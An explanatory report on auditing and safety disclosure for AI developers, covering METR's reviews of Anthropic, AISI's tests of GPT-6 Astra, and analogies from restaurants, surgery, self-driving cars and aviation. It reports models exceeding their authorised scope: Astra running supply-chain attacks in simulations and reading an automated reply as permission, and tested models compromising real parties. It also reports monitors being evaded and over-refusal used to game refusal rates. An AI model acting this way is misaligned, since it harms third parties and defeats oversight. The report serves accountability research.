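Another disagreement was about a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, the company's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do that job within three months, even with modest improvements to the tools around it. At first, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

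During the next review, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that, after follow-up, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. Below 50% was the lowest option on the form, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic also followed up only on answers that implied higher risk, so any mistakes in the other direction would have stayed in the results.

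METR concluded in May that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. That reasoning is sound for judging the model in May, but a developer doesn't have months of public use to draw on when it decides whether to release a model, so the review offers little support for Anthropic's case at release. The review also didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by May.

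### What Anthropic could withhold

METR read all five passages redacted from the public version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it agreed with Anthropic that the passage was commercially sensitive. It would have preferred the safety label to mention operational security as well, and it thought some information from one passage could have been published with little harm. It otherwise accepted the redactions, which had little influence on its conclusions. Readers who can't see the passages therefore have an outside reviewer's assurance that the redactions don't conceal a serious problem.

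Anthropic could also redact METR's reviews. In March, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's. The May review had no redactions. More importantly, Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR says this was because the process is still a pilot, and it wants developers in future reviews to be able to redact only sensitive information, with no other control over publication.

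Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the reports. This weakens the veto, because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. But a reviewer could still soften a criticism to avoid a veto without anyone noticing, and only a contract with no veto can remove that worry.

Each 2026 review has two versions, because Anthropic revised or planned to revise its report in response to METR's criticisms. For the sabotage report, the changes led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original report. Otherwise they would overestimate how good the company's argument was before an outsider helped to repair it.

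Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, may also request an external review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust could request one for the August 2026 risk report but had not done so. An external review could be much less than an audit, so this power is not a right to demand an audit. But the trust had good reason to request a review, because Anthropic based its decision to raise its misalignment risk rating to "low" in September on that report.

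### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to the launch announcement, as quoted by Gooding, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. On 28 September, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which ranked the two models in the opposite order.

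A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. AISI gave the models a cybersecurity task in a simulated environment and observed whether they attacked projects outside the task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block this behaviour, so the figures describe how the models behave without that safeguard.

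The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, because OpenAI and AISI tested different situations. OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its employees' everyday coding work. Gooding reports that 34 of the resulting flags, or about one for every 1,600 tasks, were for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. AISI's scenarios included hard hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed. Astra may break rules less often than Sol in ordinary work but more often when it is stuck on a hacking task. The second situation resembles the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, so AISI's result is important even if it is weak evidence about typical customer use.

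Astra also behaved better than Sol in AISI's own tests in that it often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The only reply it received was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI included some of AISI's findings in its system card on the day of release, although Gooding points out that the launch announcement left them out. In the system card's results, Astra pursued supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it. The 12% seems to include attempts as well as completed attacks, yet it is lower than the 29.2% in AISI's own report, so the two figures probably come from different sets of scenarios.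 They don't show that the model changed.

Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. This caveat fairly describes the difference between OpenAI's result of zero and AISI's 29.2%.

AISI's evidence also has an important weakness. Astra often suspected its environment was simulated, so it may have attacked because it believed nobody would be hurt. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" the model would try this outside a simulation.

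AISI tested OpenAI's next flagship model before its November release and published the results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and it expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Sol never succeeded.

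These tests again ran without cyber safeguards. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model had stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Both accounts can be right, because AISI measured how dangerous the model would be if the protections failed, while OpenAI described the protections themselves. Judging the remaining risk requires evidence on both. The public saw AISI's results two weeks after the model went on sale. AISI is a government research body, not a regulator, so it can warn about a model but cannot block its release.

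### Objections to audits

An old objection to auditing is that auditors depend on the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI evaluators already rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. They propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, earn revenue from several sources and wait before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. These rules address payment better than access. An auditor that needs a developer's permission to examine the developer's next model still has a reason to be lenient, unless a law requires the developer to give auditors access.

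There may also be too few qualified auditors. METR's three reviews took four to ten weeks each and covered only parts of one company's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors, automating routine checks and letting a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as biology and security. Developers would also need to provide staff, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that each appoint one person to coordinate with the evaluators. More auditors will help only if they are good, which is harder to ensure if their numbers grow quickly.

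There is no settled standard for auditing AI developers, and evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts with individually negotiated terms. An auditor can still begin by checking whether a developer told the truth and kept its own promises, as METR did when it compared Anthropic's survey claim with the actual answers. This works well for factual claims but badly for vague commitments, and the safety frameworks that were scored contained almost no measurable targets for safeguards. Outside standards are still necessary because a developer that promises little can easily pass an audit of its promises.

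Deep access creates security risks because an evaluator could leak a developer's secrets, carry ideas to a competitor or misuse a model that has no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can let evaluators run tests through a controlled interface without handing over the model, record the evaluators' activity, and keep the most sensitive documents on-site. Other industries routinely use such measures. Developers face security risks even without auditors, and at least two have already had AI research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

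AISI has encountered this risk in its own testing. In July 2026, models it was testing took 19 actions aimed at compromising real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, all linked to a few connected behaviours. AISI disclosed the incident and worked with the software site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

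OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests that year, so keeping outsiders away would not have removed the danger. But preventing accidents can weaken the evidence. AISI's later test of Astra was safe because everything in it was simulated, so nobody can be sure the model would have behaved the same way in reality.

The hardest objection to answer is that an audit can make people too confident. An auditor might examine one model for three weeks, and customers might hear only that the company "passed an audit". Assurance levels are meant to prevent this by stating how much the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when its assumptions stop holding. Both ideas help careful readers, but a company's marketing department can leave out the assurance level and the expiry terms. Similarly, a company could accurately quote METR's agreement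 in its May review that the risk was very low, but omit its finding that the evidence was inadequate. The best protection is for auditors to publish their own conclusions, so that anyone can check the quotation.

### Laws and pledges

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other recent measures by providing for annual audits from 2028. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 two months later. At that pace, a developer would release about six models between audits. Annual audits therefore suit things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, how the company investigates incidents and whether it follows its own framework. Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of systems that change quickly.

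California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. A registry can make auditors easier to find and compare, but it doesn't by itself require any developer to hire one. SB 53 doesn't either. It requires developers to report on outside evaluators' involvement, but a developer could meet that requirement by reporting that there was none.

Donald Trump and executives from six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the main penalty for a company that ignores it is embarrassment. It could still matter if customers or insurers begin to ask for the auditor's report, because they can make it a condition of an enforceable contract.

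Anthropic and OpenAI made a more specific promise earlier that month. In his call for a slower pace of AI development, Dario Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. These pledges are voluntary as well.

METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks embedded at Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could read the researcher's planning notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A pre-release test of a model's answers would not have revealed the weakness or why it was hard to exploit.

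METR also assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which shows that competing companies can agree to the same outside assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Whether the new pledges go beyond these pilots depends on their terms, especially whether evaluators can choose what to examine and publish an unfavourable conclusion without the company's permission.

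## What compulsory disclosure has done in other industries

The laws that require AI developers to publish or file safety information are too new to judge whether they make models safer. Even if attack success rates fell, the laws might not be the cause, because developers also have commercial reasons to improve their defences. Small developers that the laws don't cover differ too much from the large ones to serve as a comparison. The Stanford-led transparency index got some companies to publish more, but publishing more doesn't necessarily mean they behave differently.

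Other industries offer better tests of what disclosure does. When a government requires disclosure from a known date, and only in some places, economists can compare results there with results elsewhere.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, starting on 16 January 1998. County inspectors had scored restaurants out of 100 for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers their scores. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more earned an A card for the window, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant below 70 got a card with its actual score.

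In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie examined inspections, sales tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the change. Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90, but much of the rise came from new scoring rules, one of which added about eight points in July 1997. After allowing for those rules, they attributed a rise of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, to compulsory cards.

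The cards gave restaurants a financial reason to improve. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its score. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and lowered it by 1% at C restaurants. For an average restaurant, with revenue of about $260,000 a year, the gain from posting an A was nearly $15,000.

Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Until they did, restaurants there received the same cards but could choose whether to post them. Their scores rose by 3.9%, perhaps because owners expected posting to become compulsory. Revenue at their A restaurants rose by only 3.3%, and B and C restaurants did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers who saw no card assumed the inspector had not visited yet. Dye's theory of disclosure predicts that silence will do a seller little harm when buyers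 think the seller may have nothing to disclose.

Inspectors used the same checklist for every restaurant, and restaurants did not choose their inspectors. Customers saw the grade at the door and could eat elsewhere. AI reporting mostly lacks these features. Developers usually run their own tests, and a customer has to look for the result in a long system card. A corporate security team can look it up and then buy from a competitor, but few ordinary users will.

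Where information appears can affect how people respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Posting the scores reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning message on the pages of the worst performers reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to get a second one. An AI developer could similarly show the attack success rate on the screen where a customer switches on a browser agent.

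Outside inspectors can still be lenient. After Los Angeles introduced the cards, a conspicuous number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Some owners may have stopped improving once they reached an A, but Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors ignored violations to help restaurants that would otherwise have just missed it. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003, which could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both. An AI auditor would face similar pressure if a result just below a threshold would delay a release. Publishing exact scores alongside pass-or-fail results would at least let outsiders notice a cluster at the threshold.

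### Whether fewer people fell ill

Jin and Leslie's most influential finding was that compulsory cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. The drop suggested that kitchens had become safer, whereas higher scores alone could have come from lenient inspectors. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have adopted restaurant grades since the study came out in 2003. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the hospital result in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

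Ho and colleagues found that Jin and Leslie's result, which was based on hospital records from 1995 to 1999, did not hold up. The longer series, from 1983 to 2009, includes a large salmonella outbreak that struck Southern California before Los Angeles introduced its cards. Contaminated eggs from a single ranch seem to have been the main cause. The outbreak was fading across the region by 1998, when reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 40% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

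The researchers then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. They found a similar apparent effect, although none of the counties had changed its grading policy.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They found that admissions in Los Angeles still fell relative to the rest of California, but the fall was not significant when they compared the county only with its Southern California neighbours. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but illness in those counties began falling years before the cards existed, and the end of the outbreak explains the decline in both places. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence that disclosure protected anyone's health. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and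 revenue.

A developer's attack success rate, like a hygiene score, measures performance on an inspection. The equivalent of hospital admissions would be the number of customers harmed by hijacked agents, divided by the number of agents in use. Outsiders lack the usage figures to calculate that rate. Even if they had them, a fall in the rate might be due to a change in attackers' behavior, as the fall in California was due to the end of the outbreak.

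Los Angeles may also be an unusually favourable case. Ho and colleagues describe the wider evidence on compulsory disclosure as mixed. In one study they cite, report cards on nursing homes made patients only slightly more likely to choose better-rated homes. In another, school grades affected local house prices at first, but the effect later weakened.

### Report cards for heart surgery

Leslie warned against applying the restaurant result everywhere. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he thought health insurers facing a report card might change their behaviour to get the best grade, even if the criteria were not right for them. Something similar had already happened in heart surgery.

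In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on the results of coronary bypass operations. *Is more information better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national records from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, to study how the cards affected which patients had surgery and how they fared afterwards. Hospitals performed fewer bypasses on severely ill patients and instead gave them less effective treatments that did not count towards the report card.

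One benefit, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that a larger share of the sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases. But Dranove and colleagues found that the cards, on balance, increased spending on care and worsened health, especially among sicker patients. They concluded that the policy did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

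A hospital's published death rate can improve while more people die. Suppose a hospital operates on 100 healthier patients, of whom 1% die, and on 20 severely ill patients, of whom 10% die. Its death rate is 3 in 120, or 2.5%. If it stops operating on the severely ill, the rate falls to 1%. But if 20% of those patients then die under a less effective treatment, total deaths rise from three to five.

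Regulators can adjust each hospital's rate for how ill its patients were, but the adjustment depends on patient records. A surgeon who examines a patient may notice risks that the records don't contain, and can then still improve the hospital's adjusted rate by turning that patient away.

An AI developer can improve its refusal rate in the same way, by training its model to refuse legitimate requests along with malicious ones. Anthropic's figure for how often its models help with permitted requests makes this visible. A surgical report card would have needed a similar figure, such as the number of severely ill patients each hospital declined to operate on.

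Developers can also choose easier tests, and no regulator adjusts their prompt injection scores for the difficulty of the attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark partly solves this by using the same attacks on every model. But developers don't have to use it, so one that expects to do badly can leave it out of its system card.

### Self-driving cars in California

Companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads used to report every year how many miles the cars had driven autonomously and how often the autonomous mode had switched off, which was called a "disengagement". Because they included mileage, the reports had the denominator that most AI incident reports lack, but they were still a poor basis for comparing companies.

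*Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, cites 124 failures in 635,868 miles for Waymo, or about one every 5,100 miles, and 178 in 3,125 miles for Delphi, or about one every 18 miles. That is a nearly 300-fold difference. The group used the reports to argue that the technology wasn't ready, but the reports can't show how much safer Waymo's cars were. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that companies could choose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and that the reports left out simulations, private roads and some testing in other states. A company that tested on quiet roads could report fewer disengagements than one that chose difficult junctions.

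*Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) warns that companies may also have counted different events as disengagements. Official descriptions of the rule still differ. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a disengagement as a deactivation that follows a technical failure or is needed for safety. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the old reporting requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the broader reading would have looked worse than an equally safe company that followed the narrower one. Its test drivers would also have had a reason to wait longer before taking control.

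Trends were hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the lowest rate reported by any company fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, but cautions that a company may change the threshold at which its software hands over control, and that the public data does not show the underlying cause of a failure. Disengagements were also a distant proxy for harm. An earlier analysis, summarised in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), found one accident for every 178 disengagements.

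In April 2026, the department dropped the reports, writing that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new rules require companies to report their total mileage and three narrower kinds of event:

| Event | What counts | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, and a test driver takes over | Testing and deployed |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Testing and deployed |
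| Hard braking | On a road with a limit of 35 mph or more, the car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s | Testing |

The new rules include the system failure measure that industry requested to avoid reporting routine events, but they also add duties. Under the old rules, a company with a deployment permit did not have to send the department disengagement or crash reports. The department had learned of immobilised cars only from social media and the news. The main drawback of the change is that nobody can compare the new figures directly with more than a decade of old ones.

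The hard-braking rule comes closest to a fixed definition because a car's sensors can show whether an event counts, whereas "system failure" still leaves room for judgement. An AI regulator could write a rule like the hard-braking one for agents, for example by requiring developers to count how many tasks an agent runs and how often it sends data to an address outside its permitted list. The legal definitions of an AI incident are much more like the old disengagement rule, since SB 53 leaves a developer to judge whether a model's deception shows a "materially" higher risk.

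California also gave its regulator more ways to act on the reports. Previously, the regulator could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it rarely did. One exception was Cruise, owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had hit her. The regulator revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the dragging began. The regulator can now also reduce a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, which it may be more willing to do than shut the company down. The American AI laws rely mainly on fines, and California doesn't require a permit to release a model.

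### Confidential reporting in aviation

Publishing safety figures works by penalizing poor performance, which also gives people a reason to hide it. Aviation has a separate system that protects people who report problems. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They find that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because someone who fears a fine will not volunteer information to the body that can impose it. They suggest that governments wanting both may need separate systems.

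Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, gave the job of running it to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA can guarantee anonymity to people who send in reports and offer them some protection from liability, so a pilot can describe a mistake that nobody else noticed. The drawback is that anonymous, voluntary reports can't show the public which airline makes the most mistakes or how often mistakes happen.

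Other parts of the aviation system collect information from as many people as possible. A longer version of the paper by Wei and Heim (2025) counts at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. It also cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Bird strikes are probably easier to report because they are seldom the pilot's fault, whereas an AI developer that reports a misbehaving model is reporting on its own work.

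Pesticide reports come from an even wider range of sources, including farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, because the harm can appear far from the manufacturer. Harm from AI agents can also appear far from the developer. In both the Hugging Face breach and the wiki incident, outsiders went public before OpenAI did. SB 53 provides for a hotline for the public to report incidents. Independent databases also record AI incidents, but Wei and Heim find that they often lack the detail needed to learn from an event. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems besides independent databases.

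AI has parts of aviation's reporting system but not its central bargain, which protects people in exchange for their reports. OpenAI's employees can flag a case to their employer, and the confidential reports that SB 53 requires go to the same state government that can penalise the developer. Keeping those reports confidential limits what the public learns, but the developer still has a reason to define an incident narrowly.

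Britain's AI Security Institute could play NASA's role, since it is a government body with technical expertise and no power to punish. It would be difficult to decide whom to protect. NASA's system mainly protects individuals, and an AI version could protect an engineer who reports that someone switched off a monitor. If it also protected the company, the company might report a serious failure confidentially to escape the penalty.

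Aviation also separates investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority. Companies cooperate partly because doing so gives them access to information about the accident. By contrast, when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI decided which weeks they could examine.
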